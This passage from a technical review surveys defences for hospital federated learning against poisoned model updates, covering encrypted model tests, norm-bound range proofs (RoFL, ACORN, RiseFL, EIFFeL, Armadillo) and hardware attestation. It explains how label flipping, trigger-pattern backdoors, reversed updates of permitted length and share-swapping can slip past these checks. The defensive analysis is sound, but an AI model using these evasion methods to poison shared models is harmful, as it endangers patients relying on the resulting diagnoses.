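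They also assume that hospitals follow the protocol even when their data are poisoned. The hospital under test helps calculate its own score, because it holds the other half of its key. A technician who flips labels does not interfere with that calculation, but a dishonest hospital could return false numbers, and SFPA has no proof that would expose them.

### Results on heart and thyroid disease

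Ma and colleagues divided the records of 303 heart patients among three simulated hospitals. They also formed ten simulated hospitals, with 100 records each, from a set of 3,163 thyroid patients. To poison a hospital, they copied between 10% and 90% of its records, flipped the labels on the copies and added them to its data. The attack was fairly mild, since the false copies never outnumbered the true records.

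Without an attack, the shared forest was 85.6% accurate on heart disease and 97.5% on thyroid disease. Under attack, the undefended model became less accurate as more hospitals or records were poisoned. With the test, accuracy stayed between 83% and 84.5% on heart disease, even when two of the three hospitals were poisoned, and between 84.3% and 97.4% on thyroid disease.

The result with two poisoned hospitals shows the advantage of reference cases. They give the cloud an outside standard, so the test, unlike the median, can work even when most hospitals are poisoned.

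The heart experiment is less convincing than it looks. Ma and colleagues set aside a third of the data, 101 of 303 patients, for both the reference cases and the final accuracy measurement. Their main timing run used 100 reference cases, so the same patients probably served both purposes, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

With 30 trees per hospital and 100 reference cases, the test took 1,793 seconds, or about half an hour. Combining the forests without it took 10 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the number of trees and cases. Ma and colleagues also used 1,024-bit keys, which are short by current standards. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives 3,072 bits as the minimum for a standard level of security with this kind of encryption. Longer keys would make the test even slower.

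The shared forest stays encrypted after training. A patient sends encrypted symptoms and, about six seconds later, gets a diagnosis that only the patient can read. At that rate, a hospital would need more than an hour and a half to test the model on 1,000 of its own patients. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the model is encrypted during training too, so nobody can feasibly check how useful it is before training ends. Encryption can therefore make it harder for hospitals to use their simplest defence, which is to test each new model themselves.

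### Splitting a model between a hospital and the cloud

Kalapaaking and colleagues use multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's inputs. It relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces.

Suppose all arithmetic wraps round at 100. One hospital splits the value 20 into 63 and 57, which add up to 120, or 20 after wrapping. Another splits 35 into 81 and 54. Each hospital sends its first piece to one server and its second piece to another:

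| | First server | Second server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 63 | 57 | 20 |
| Second hospital | 81 | 54 | 35 |
| Sum | 44 | 11 | 55 |

Each server adds its own column, and the two sums together give the correct total of 55. No one can work out a value from a single piece, because a piece of 63 could belong to any value from 0 to 99. Kalapaaking and colleagues wrap at a large prime number and can use more than two pieces.

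A neural network also needs operations that are harder than addition, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For these, a trusted third party chooses a random mask and prepares two half-functions, one for the hospital and one for the cloud provider. If the hidden number is 7 and the mask is 50, both sides see only 57. Each puts 57 into its half-function, and the two outputs add up to the right answer, 7, though neither output reveals anything alone.

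To test a model, the cloud provider splits a set of verified medical images, the hospital splits its model, and the two sides jointly calculate the model's answers. They put the answers back together, and the cloud provider compares them with a threshold, whose value Kalapaaking and colleagues do not give. If the model passes, the cloud provider forwards its share of the model to a group of blockchain nodes, which work with the hospitals to combine the accepted models. The nodes store the result if most of them calculated the same hash. Every hospital then receives the combined model.

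The third party must not collude with either side. If it gave the masks to the cloud provider, the provider could uncover values from the hospital's model. A hospital that had the masks could uncover the test images and train its model to pass the test.

The cloud provider also sees each model's output for each image. Kalapaaking and colleagues say that their encryption prevents membership inference, but even with the parameters hidden, a provider could include a particular patient's scan among the test images and look for signs that the model was trained on it.

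A dishonest hospital might also pass the test with one model and contribute another. In the example above, the value 20 is split into 63, which is held elsewhere, and 57, which the hospital keeps. After the test, the hospital could replace its 57 with 17. The pieces would then sum to 80, which stands for −20 when numbers wrap at 100, so the parameter's sign would be reversed. A commitment to each piece before the test would prevent this, but Kalapaaking and colleagues do not describe one.

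Tests of the system used ten simulated hospitals, with 109,309 retinal scans in four classes and 236,386 kidney-cell images in eight classes. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels. Attackers flipped the labels of a chosen class.

| | Retinal scans | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost with 1 of 10 hospitals malicious | 7 points | up to 9 points |
| Accuracy lost with 5 of 10 hospitals malicious | up to 22 points | up to 26 points |

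Without an attack, the shared model reached 72% accuracy on the retinal scans. The test removed every poisoned model and restored accuracy to about that level, even with five malicious hospitals. The test took about 200 seconds longer on encrypted models than on unencrypted ones.

Honest and poisoned models were easy to tell apart in this test. On retinal scans, honest hospitals' own models averaged about 50% accuracy and poisoned ones about 30%. Kalapaaking and colleagues also divided the images evenly, so every honest hospital's data resembled the reference images. They do not report how the test would work for a hospital with unusual patients.

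Encryption can reduce accuracy as well as add time. Amin, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI*, classified tissue images with 96.12% accuracy on unencrypted data and 90.02% on encrypted data. That six-point drop is about as large as the one a single malicious hospital caused in the retinal model.

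### Where the reference cases come from

SFPA's cloud collects its reference cases from "benign" hospitals. But the test is meant to find out which hospitals are benign, so the federation has to trust some of them before it starts. Kalapaaking and colleagues have the cloud provider collect the reference cases, which would require a way to obtain medical images and expert diagnoses. Raza and colleagues' heartbeat detector has the same difficulty with its public dataset.

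The cases also have to represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. If a condition affects one patient in 200, the chance that 100 randomly chosen cases include nobody with it is

$$(1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 0.61.$$

A model that always misses the condition would then usually pass, but a children's hospital's model may be excellent for children and still fail a test made up of adults' scans. Adding children's scans would help, but the hospital best placed to supply them may be the one whose model is being tested.

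Adding reference cases does not help detect a backdoor, because those cases would not normally contain the trigger. A backdoored model can classify all of them correctly, whether there are 100 or 100,000. The same model would also pass if it were unencrypted. Neither SFPA nor the system by Kalapaaking and colleagues was tested against a backdoor.

Both systems therefore certify only that a hidden model did well enough on a particular set of cases, provided that everyone followed the protocol.

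### When a comparison gives the update away

Later systems mostly compared encrypted updates with one another or with a baseline. They therefore didn't need patients' records as reference cases, but the comparisons sometimes leaked information.

Wu and colleagues found such a leak in ShieldFL, a 2022 system with two servers. To compare a participant's update with the previous round's result, the first server adds the same random mask to both and the second server decrypts them. If the update is 7, the previous result is 5 and the mask is 100, the second server gets 107 and 105 and can calculate that the update and the previous result differ by 2. Every participant knows the previous result, so if one of them passes it to the second server, that server can work out every participant's update.

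Their repair multiplies the encrypted numbers first and then masks the products with fresh noise each time. It still needs a trusted key centre and two servers that do not collude. If one server is malicious, the updates stay private, but the result is not guaranteed to be correct. Wu and colleagues also say their design does not fully address backdoors that adapt to the defence.

In *A Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving, and Poisoning Attack-Resilient Federated Learning Framework*, Mbonu, Maple and colleagues (2025) set out to check the servers as well. Each participant splits its update between two servers, as in the table above. The servers calculate each update's distance from the average and reject updates whose distance is unusually large compared with the median. Mbonu and colleagues adapted this screening from LSFL, an earlier system in which Wu and colleagues report another privacy leak.

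The published algorithm also has a leak. Suppose a participant splits an update of 20 into 14 for the first server and 6 for the second, and the average update is 16. To calculate the distance, the second server sends the first server half of its piece minus half the average: 3 − 8 = −5. The first server knows the average, so it can add 8 to get 3, double that to get 6, and add its own 14 to recover the complete update of 20. It can do this even if the servers do not collude and both follow the instructions.

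The check on the servers also fails to detect a server that misreports its own sum. Each server publishes the sum of its pieces, and participants verify that the two sums add up to the announced total. If the true sums are 44 and 11, the total is 55. If a dishonest first server reports 64 instead of 44, the total becomes 75, and the check succeeds because 64 + 11 = 75.

The servers in this framework only check whether updates look normal, and participants don't have to prove anything about them. Mbonu and colleagues tested it with 100 participants on handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects, not on medical data. They tried five kinds of attack, including backdoors, with 10% to 40% of participants malicious. Accuracy stayed above 60% throughout, and rounds took no longer than with plain averaging.

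### VFEFL: participants prove their own weights

*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) uses a single server and requires participants to prove what they send. It uses functional encryption, in which a functional key reveals only the result of one chosen calculation instead of decrypting the whole message. Here the calculation is a weighted sum of the updates, so the server can decrypt the sum but not the individual updates. Each participant creates its own key and supplies a share of the functional key, so the scheme needs no trusted key centre. At least two participants must be honest.

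The weights do the screening. The server trains a baseline model $W_0$ on a small clean dataset and sends it to everyone. A participant with model $W_i$ gets the weight

$$y_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle W_i, W_0\rangle}{\langle W_i, W_i\rangle}\right),$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose the baseline is (1, 1). A participant that sends (2, 1) gets a weight of 3/5 and contributes (1.2, 0.6). If it multiplies its model by ten and sends (20, 10), its weight falls to 30/500 and it still contributes (1.2, 0.6). If it sends (−2, −1), its weight is zero. Exaggeration gains nothing, and a model that points away from the baseline has no influence.

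Since the server cannot see the models, each participant calculates its own weight. It then gives two zero-knowledge proofs:

- The weight is the right one for the model it encrypted.
- It built its share of the functional key correctly, from the same secret key and weight.

A participant therefore can't claim extra weight or sabotage the decryption with a bad key. But the proofs don't cover training, so a hospital with flipped labels can still pass them by giving its weight and key honestly.

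Cai and colleagues assume, without requiring proof, that the server follows the protocol, which includes training the baseline on clean data. If the server poisoned the baseline, honest participants would have to prove that their weights matched the poisoned version.

The rule may also be too lenient late in training. It compares whole models, not the changes made in a round, and all the models in a round start from the same parameters. When the changes are small compared with the parameters, the rule hardly distinguishes harmful changes from helpful ones. Suppose the models start from (100, 100) and the baseline moves to (101, 100). An attacker that moves the opposite way, to (99, 100), gets a weight of 1.01, slightly more than a participant that matches the baseline exactly.

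Cai and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that any number of attackers can do, but the limit is loose. If $W_{\text{opt}}$ is the best possible model, the limit allows the trained model to be as far from it as $2\lVert W_{\text{opt}}\rVert$, which is twice as far as a useless model whose parameters are all zero.

The experiments are more encouraging. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1% when 20% of participants sent random models, and the system also withstood enlarged updates, attacks designed against its rule, and label flipping by 10% of participants. The researchers used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs of objects, but no medical data. They also assume in their proof that the server's clean data come from the same distribution as the participants' data, which would rarely be true of hospitals.

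Computing time is a serious obstacle. In one round on handwritten digits, a server running on an ordinary computer needed 594 seconds to verify the encrypted models and 1,015 seconds to combine and decrypt them. That is about 27 minutes per round, or 45 hours for 100 rounds, and networks for medical images are usually much larger. SFPA's test took half an hour, but a federation has to run it only once.

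*SRFed* (Lu, 2026) also uses functional encryption without a trusted third party, and needs no clean dataset. The server compares each layer of an encrypted model with the same layer of the current shared model, then groups participants with similar results and filters out those it judges malicious. Lu designed this method for data that differ between participants and considers two attacks, label flipping and random noise. The method again requires the server to follow the protocol and, because it has no reference data, also depends on an honest majority.

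## Proving that a hidden update stays within limits: RoFL and its successors

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) had participants prove that the norm of a hidden update, its length as a vector, is below a limit. This is simpler than what VFEFL's participants prove about a hidden model. The aggregator still sees only the sum of the updates, but no participant can overwrite the model by sending an enormous update. The proof doesn't stop an attacker who sends an update of normal length in a harmful direction, or one who gradually teaches the model to misread a rare kind of case. Later systems made such proofs much more efficient and allowed other checks, but a hospital that trains honestly on false records can still send an update within the length limit.

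### One round of RoFL

RoFL builds on secure aggregation, in which random masks hide each update and the aggregator can remove them only from the total. A round works as follows:

1. Each participant trains on its records and rounds every parameter of its update to a whole number of, say, 8 or 16 bits.
2. It commits to each of these numbers, using its secure-aggregation masks as the random part of the commitments.
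3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden numbers are within the limit.
4. The aggregator verifies the proofs and discards any update whose proof fails.
5. The aggregator combines the remaining commitments and opens only their total.

For a parameter $w$ and a mask $r$, the main part of the commitment is

$$C(w, r) = g^{w} h^{r},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are fixed and public. This is the Pedersen commitment that Lesaignoux and colleagues use, written with multiplication instead of addition. Multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, so commitments to 5 and 7 combine into a commitment to 12:

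$$g^{5}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{7}h^{r_2} = g^{12}h^{r_1+r_2}.$$

The masking protocol gives the aggregator $r_1 + r_2$ but neither mask separately. The aggregator divides by $h^{r_1+r_2}$, which leaves $g^{12}$, and searches for the exponent. The search is quick because the totals are small, and finding 262,000 of them took 0.39 seconds. The aggregator can't unmask a single hospital's commitment this way because it doesn't know that hospital's mask.

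A dishonest participant could use one mask in its commitment and another in the masking protocol, which would scramble the total. RoFL therefore adds a second value, $g^r$, to each commitment. The aggregator multiplies these values and compares the product with the total mask. A mismatch shows that somebody cheated but not who, so the aggregator abandons the round and tries a different group of participants. That is reasonable with a large pool of phones, but if a federation has ten hospitals and all of them take part in every round, there is no other group to try, and one saboteur could halt the training.

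### How a range proof works

A range proof shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. Suppose a participant has committed to 5 and wants to prove that its number is between 0 and 7. In binary, 5 is 101, or 4 + 0 + 1. In essence, the participant commits to each of the three digits and proves that each digit $x$ satisfies $x(x-1) = 0$, which is true only of 0 and 1. It also proves that the digits, multiplied by 4, 2 and 1 respectively, add up to the committed number. Three binary digits can only represent whole numbers from 0 to 7, so the number must be in range.

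RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a proof system that merges the range proofs for all the parameters into one. If there are $\ell$ parameters and each range is $b$ bits long, the merged proof contains

$$2(\log_2 b + \log_2 \ell) + 4$$

group elements. For 262,144 parameters of 8 bits this is only 46 elements, or about 1.5 kilobytes. The commitments take up far more space than the range proof.

The federation can limit each parameter separately or limit the norm of the whole update. Separate limits are easier to check but looser. If all 262,144 parameters are at their limit, the norm is 512 times that limit.

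To prove a limit on the norm, a participant also commits to the square of every parameter and proves that the squares are correct. The aggregator combines these commitments into a commitment to the sum of squares, and one more range proof shows that the sum is small enough. Each parameter still needs its own range proof, because the arithmetic wraps round at a large prime number. If it wrapped at 101, the update (10, 1) would have a sum of squares of 101, which would count as 0, so the update would appear to have no length.

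An auditor who had the commitments and proofs could repeat the aggregator's checks without contacting the participants. This makes RoFL's evidence stronger than a log of the aggregator's own decisions.

### Opposite updates have the same length

The update (3, 4) has a norm of $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. Its reverse, (−3, −4), also has a norm of 5, so a limit of 5 admits both. A range proof for the reversed update is valid and reveals nothing about the update's direction to the aggregator.

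The limit still reduces the damage. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted hospitals send (3, 4). Without a limit, the tenth can send (−30, −40), which makes the average (−0.3, −0.4) and reverses the training. With a limit of 5, the most effective reversal it can send is (−3, −4). The average is then (2.4, 3.2), so the model moves in the right direction, but only 80% as far as it would if the tenth hospital had also sent (3, 4).

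If $n$ participants have equal weights and the limit is $B$, swapping one permitted update for another moves the average by at most

$$\frac{2B}{n}.$$

With a limit of 5, one attacker among 1,000 phones can move the average by 0.01 in every round, and one attacker among ten hospitals can move it by 1.

### What the limit stopped

Lycklama and colleagues tested limits against attackers who wanted the model to misread one kind of image and work normally otherwise. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 simulated participants, 30 of them in each round, and everyday photographs from 100 participants, 40 of them in each round. Some attackers targeted common images and tried to make the model read 7s as 1s or green cars as birds. Others targeted rare images, such as 7s written in the European style or aeroplanes in the colours of Southwest Airlines.

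Without a limit, a single participant planted the common errors in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for digits or 100 for photographs. Limiting the update's norm to 4 for digits and 5 for photographs stopped this attack, even when the attacker knew the limit and used one of three methods designed to work within it.

An attacker who took part in every round was harder to stop. Without a limit, the model made the attacker's chosen error on more than 95% of the targeted digits and more than 80% of the targeted photographs. A limit of 5 was still enough to prevent this for photographs, but digits needed a tighter limit of 1. Neither limit noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. Much tighter limits slowed training because honest participants had to shorten their updates too much.

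A good limit also changes during training, because honest updates shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues recommend setting it at 1.5 times the median of the norms that participants report. Participants don't need to prove their reports, because the median stays reliable if fewer than half of them report false values. Under this rule, the limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for photographs. Attacks on common images then succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training.

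The protection weakened as the share of attackers grew. On digits, the attack had almost no effect when up to 6.6% of a round's participants were malicious, but it worked more than half the time at 26.7%. One dishonest hospital in ten falls between these figures. On photographs, the attack's success rate stayed low when up to 5% of participants were malicious and passed 50% only when half were malicious.

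### Why rare cases get through

The limit did not stop a persistent attacker from planting errors on rare images. With only one attacker per round, the attack's success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds for the European 7s and after 500 rounds for the aeroplanes. Small updates were enough because few honest participants have similar images, so their updates do little to counteract the attacker's. The model also learned to give the attacker's chosen answer to images of pure random noise within 100 rounds.

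In a related experiment, the most worrying one for hospitals, the attackers added a small pattern of pixels to common images. These images then behaved like rare ones, because no honest participant had images with the pattern. It improved the attack's success by more than 85% for digits and 25% for photographs. A small bright square in the corner of chest X-rays would probably have the same advantage, so a limit on length tends to miss the classic backdoor too.

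These attackers also didn't need to tamper with their updates. Participants who mislabelled rare images and then trained honestly were at least about half as successful as those who crafted updates. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that a good limit removes most of the advantage of model poisoning over data poisoning. That is a real gain, but it doesn't affect a technician who only edits labels.

Tightening the limit until rare attacks fail would also stop the model from learning genuine rare cases. Lycklama and colleagues are less concerned about persistent attacks because a server seldom selects the same phone in many rounds. Hospitals usually take part in every round, so the tests with one persistent attacker are a better guide to hospital federations than their conclusion about phones.

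### Removing a bad update without stopping the round

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is designed to prevent a saboteur from halting the training. The participants check one another. Each splits its update and its proof into shares and gives one share to every other participant.

The shares are points on a curve. To hide the number 7, a participant might choose the line $7 + 2x$ and give four others its values at $x$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 9, 11, 13 and 15. A holder can learn nothing about the 7 from one share, but any two shares determine the line. If a dishonest holder reports 20 instead of 13, the other three points still lie on one line, so the aggregator can recover the 7 and see which report was false. Curves of higher degree protect against more dishonest holders.

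This redundancy lets the aggregator reject a bad update and add up the rest, even if some checkers lie. The number of malicious participants must be below $(n-1)/3$, rounded down. A federation of 50 hospitals can withstand 15 malicious ones, and a federation of ten can withstand two. A federation of four can't withstand any, so the system would not have helped the four centres that Raggio and colleagues studied.

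EIFFeL also supports any check that can be written as additions and multiplications with public settings. One such check could require each update to point in roughly the same direction as a reference update, which the aggregator computes from a small clean dataset. If the reference is (3, 4), this check rejects (−3, −4). But the federation then needs trusted reference data, as do the systems that test encrypted models. The check could also reject an honest update from a children's hospital because it points in a different direction.

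Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report 2.4 seconds per round with 100 participants and a model that recognises handwritten digits. They reduce the overhead partly by compressing updates before checking them. The overhead grows quickly for larger updates because every participant has to handle a share of every parameter from every other participant.

### Cheaper proofs

Bell, Gascón and colleagues made the proofs smaller in ACORN (2023). They replaced the binary digits with a theorem of Lagrange's, that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. To prove that (3, 4) has a norm of at most 6, a participant shows that

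$$6^2 - (3^2 + 4^2) = 11 = 3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2.$$

If an update is too long, subtracting its squared length from the squared limit gives a negative number, which cannot be a sum of squares. A rougher proof that all the numbers are fairly small stops clients from cheating by making the arithmetic wrap round. One version of ACORN aborts the round when it detects cheating, while the other finds and removes the cheaters but needs more rounds of messages.

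*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents RiseFL, a system that estimates an update's norm from random directions instead of requiring a separate proof for each parameter. For the update (3, 4) and the random direction (0.5, −1), multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, whose square is 6.25. The direction (1, 1.2) gives 7.8, whose square is 60.84. If the entries of the directions come from a standard normal distribution, these squares average out to 25, the square of the norm. The participant therefore proves a limit on the sum of, say, 1,000 such squares, even if the update has a million parameters.

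The participant must commit to its update before it learns the directions, or it could design an update that looks short along them. The aggregator must not choose the directions freely, because it could set them all to (1, 0, 0, …), and the check would then reveal something about the first parameter alone. In RiseFL, everyone derives the directions from a hash of the aggregator's random number and all the participants' public keys.

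Because the check only estimates an update's length, some updates over the limit can pass. With 1,000 directions, an update 1.2 times the permitted length will very probably pass, while one at 1.4 times will almost certainly fail. Zhu and colleagues calculate that an attacker can expect to do at most 1.24 times as much damage as under an exact check, or 1.08 times with 9,000 directions. An honest update within the limit has a negligible chance of failing.

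When each parameter has its own limit, RoFL can save time by checking only a random subset of the parameters, which the aggregator picks after the participants have committed to their updates. If an attacker exceeds the limit on 0.5% of the parameters, about 3,700 checks reduce the chance of missing it to one in 100 million. For 262,000 parameters, this cut a participant's proving time from 154 seconds to 9. The method isn't safe for a limit on the norm, because one unchecked parameter can make the sum of squares wrap round.

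RiseFL can remove a bad update and continue as long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious, so a federation of four can tolerate one malicious participant. It needs much less communication than EIFFeL because participants share out only the random number used in their commitments, not the whole update.

Zhu and colleagues tested RiseFL on two sets of small abdominal CT images, one of 58,850 and one of 25,221, each divided into 11 organ classes. Ten of the 100 simulated participants were malicious. They reversed and enlarged their updates, only enlarged them, added noise, or relabelled one class as another. Zhu and colleagues tried checks that limit an update's length and checks that compare it with a reference update. Accuracy was higher than without checks and close to that with an exact check on visible updates.

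These results support using the estimate in place of an exact check, but they are weaker evidence about patient safety. Zhu and colleagues report overall accuracy, not how often the model misread the relabelled organ. The reversed updates in their test were also enlarged, which made them easier to catch by length than a reversal that keeps the same length, such as sending (−3, −4) in place of (3, 4).

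### Fewer rounds of messages

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) needs three rounds of messages to add up one set of updates, whereas the version of ACORN that removes cheaters typically needs 9 to 13. Each participant encrypts its long update with a short key of 256 numbers. The aggregator adds up the encrypted updates, and a committee of participants helps it recover the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the total. Participants prove that they encrypted their updates and shared their keys correctly, and that their updates are within the limits.

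A committee member who receives a bad share can send the aggregator a complaint with proof. The aggregator can then remove the participant who sent it, and a dishonest committee member can't frame an honest participant with a false complaint.

In simulations with 1,000 participants, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN at least 203 to 341 seconds. Most of the difference was waiting time. Nobody had published an implementation of this version of ACORN, so Ma and colleagues estimated its computing time from the operations it requires.

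Hospitals would gain less than phones, because their servers rarely drop out and the aggregator doesn't have to allow for slow devices. A bigger obstacle is that the design needs a committee of more than 255 members, and the tested version uses 512, but a federation of ten to fifty hospitals doesn't have that many. Each hospital could perhaps fill many of the places, but a dishonest one would then control all of its places. Ma and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

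Armadillo also protects privacy only if the aggregator follows the protocol. RoFL and the simpler version of ACORN are meant to protect it even if the aggregator doesn't. But Ma and colleagues point out that neither has a formal proof of this when participants must also prove that their updates stay within limits, because the usual proof method fails there. A hospital that distrusts the aggregator would therefore be relying on an unproven guarantee, although this does not show that either system leaks.

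### What the proofs cost

Zhu and colleagues measured the four older systems on the same computer, using one processor thread, with 100 participants and 100,000 parameters. They wrote their own version of EIFFeL because its code was not public. Ma and colleagues tested Armadillo on a newer computer and a smaller model, so its row isn't directly comparable. All times are for one round of training.

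| System | Trust assumptions | Parameters | Participant's time | Aggregator's time | Data per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL (history) | Fewer than a third of participants malicious; aggregator may try to spy | 100,000 | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12,500 MB |
| RoFL (history) | Aggregator may try to spy, but no formal proof; a saboteur can stop the round | 100,000 | 502 s | 8,563 s | 36.6 MB |
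| ACORN, simpler version (history) | Same as RoFL | 100,000 | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL (history) | Fewer than half of participants malicious; aggregator may try to spy | 100,000 | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |
| Armadillo (2025) | Aggregator follows the protocol; large committee with few malicious members | about 16,000 | 15 s | about 0.015 s per added participant | 0.66 MB |

In all five systems, the aggregator must also be honest about which updates pass. Only RiseFL could handle a million parameters in the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. It took each participant 79 seconds and the aggregator 22 minutes.

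Hospitals may be able to handle computation and data transfer that would be too much for a phone. In RoFL's own tests, a powerful computer took 157 seconds to prove that the norm of an update with 262,000 parameters was within a limit, and the aggregator took about 20 seconds to verify each participant's proof. With ten hospitals, this would add about six minutes to a round, or ten hours to 100 rounds. Each hospital would send 75 megabytes per round, which is 72 times as much as without protection and adds up to 7.5 gigabytes over 100 rounds. For a model as small as the 4,225-parameter one that Tertulino and colleagues trained on MIMIC-IV, the proofs would take seconds.

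Large imaging models are still difficult for these systems to handle. Zhu and colleagues used a network with 11 million parameters for one of their CT collections. If RoFL's running time keeps growing in proportion to model size, proofs for such a network would take more than four hours per round with ten hospitals. RiseFL would be faster, and in either system the aggregator could divide its work among many processors.

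### One limit for unlike hospitals

For hospitals, a single limit on the length of updates is a harder problem than computing time. It suits participants whose honest updates are about equally long, and hospitals' honest updates may differ in length.

Suppose nine general hospitals have updates with a norm of about 1, and a children's hospital has one with a norm of 3 because the shared model fits its patients badly. Under the rule of 1.5 times the median, the limit is 1.5, so the children's hospital has to halve its update before submitting it. This halves its influence, even though the model has the most to learn from that hospital. Raising the limit to 3 would let it submit its full update, but would also let a dishonest general hospital send an update three times as long as those of its peers.

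An update's length can also depend on how much the hospital trained. A hospital that trains once through 8,000 records takes more steps than one that trains once through 1,000, and may end up further from the starting point. The federation could reduce this effect by having every hospital take the same number of steps.

Limits are also hard to set because hospitals multiply their updates by their record counts before masking them. A hospital with 8,000 records then submits a vector eight times as large as it would with 1,000. A common limit would cancel much of its extra weight, while a limit proportional to the count would let a hospital gain influence by overstating its count. The proofs can't verify the counts, so the federation would have to check them some other way or give all hospitals equal weight.

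### What a public rejection reveals

An honest hospital knows the limit in advance and can shorten its update to fit, so a hospital with working software should essentially never fail the length check, however unusual its patients are. A failed proof is therefore much better evidence of a fault or an attack than a flag from a screen for unusual updates.

EIFFeL publishes its list of rejected participants on a board that everyone can read. The list reveals that the system treated a hospital as malicious, though it doesn't expose the hospital's update or its patients' records. EIFFeL also lists participants that fail to deliver some of the results required of them as checkers, so a hospital could be listed because its connection failed at the wrong moment. A hospital can dispute a wrongful rejection by using the published shares to show that its update passed, in which case all the participants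 abandon the round. Only participants need to see the board for this, so a federation could restrict it to members.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that others learn nothing about an honest update beyond what the total reveals and the fact that it passed the check. Knowing that an update passed is harmless when the check is a limit on length, but the aggregator may choose a different check for every round, and some would be intrusive. In a simple model based on word counts, a parameter changes only if its word occurs in the training records. An aggregator could require the parameter for "HIV" to stay unchanged, and every hospital that passed would have disclosed that none of its records contained the word. The aggregator has to publish each check before the hospitals submit anything, so they can refuse. But a hospital that sat out only that round would reveal that its records did contain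 the word, so it would be better for the hospitals to agree on the permitted checks before training starts.

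## Proving that the agreed computation was run: IV-FED and zkFL-Health

A range proof shows only that an update's length is within the limit, so a hospital could skip half its training, or invent an update of a permitted length, and still produce a valid proof. A proof of training would show that the hospital ran the agreed training program on a particular dataset, and a separate proof of aggregation would show that the aggregator combined the updates by the agreed rule. In *SoK*, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) surveyed systems that offer one or both. They found that proofs of aggregation are comparatively mature, while proofs of training require heavy computation and rarely scale to modern models.

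Evidence about training would be useful because tests of a finished model can miss sabotage. Rizzini and colleagues cite a theoretical result that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor no efficient test can detect.

### Hardware that vouches for a hospital's training

Li and Yu (2024), in *Integrity Verifiable Privacy-preserving Federated Learning for Healthcare-IoT*, propose IV-FED, which verifies each participant's training and uses a separate mechanism to look for poisoned data. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can attest which program it ran, helps the server verify the training without repeating all of it.

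The protected area, or enclave, hides its memory from the other programs on the computer, including the operating system. It proves to a distant server what it is running through remote attestation:

1. The server sends a fresh random number, the challenge.
2. The processor hashes the program in the enclave, together with its settings and starting state. The result is the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement, the challenge and any extra data with a secret key held in the hardware.
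4. The server checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the agreed program.

In symbols, the signed message is

$$q = \text{Sign}_{sk}(m \,\Vert\, c \,\Vert\, u), \qquad m = H(\text{code} \,\Vert\, \text{settings} \,\Vert\, \text{starting state}),$$

where $c$ is the challenge, $u$ is the extra data, and $\Vert$ means joining the pieces end to end. If $u$ includes a hash of the hospital's update, the hospital can't attach the signature to a different update. The challenge stops it from reusing last week's signature. The server can trust the key because the manufacturer endorses it, as *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains.

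*VerifiableFL* (2024) points out that the measurement is taken when the program is deployed. It shows which program started, but not what the hospital did to its data beforehand. If the hospital skipped a step meant to remove personal information from the records, the measurement would be the same.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, try to cover the training itself. Their system, Sentinel, trains the model outside the enclave and uses the enclave as a recorder:

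1. The organiser of the federation adds code to the training program that reports each jump from one part of the program to another and each use of an important value.
2. The program loads the participant's records and makes them read-only, along with settings such as the batch size.
3. During training, the enclave records the program's path and how it calculates the weights, gradients and errors.
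4. The enclave signs this record together with the update and the server's challenge.
5. The server compares the record with what the agreed program should do. It rejects the update if, for example, the weights changed in any way other than through a training step.

An intruder who replaced the update after training, or swapped labels in memory while the program was running, would leave a trace. But a technician could swap the labels in the file the day before without leaving one, because the program would load the false labels and then protect them from change.

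Zhang and colleagues built Sentinel on Raspberry Pi computers and report low overhead in time and memory. They designed it to protect devices from software attacks, and it doesn't directly defend against someone with physical access. This gap is serious if the hospital is the suspect, because it owns the computer and keeps it on site. Rizzini and colleagues write that recent attacks on processors often weaken the protection of enclaves.

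Some other systems have the enclave repeat a random sample of the training steps. If a hospital falsified 100 of 1,000 steps, a check of 20 random steps would miss them all about 12% of the time. If it falsified only one, the check would miss it 98% of the time, and one false step is enough to insert a crafted update. Such checks are also slow. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Integrity Verification for Federated Learning with TEEs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that speeds them up by having the enclave pass its heaviest calculations to a graphics processor in the same machine. This made the system more than 13 times as fast as existing designs that retrain samples.

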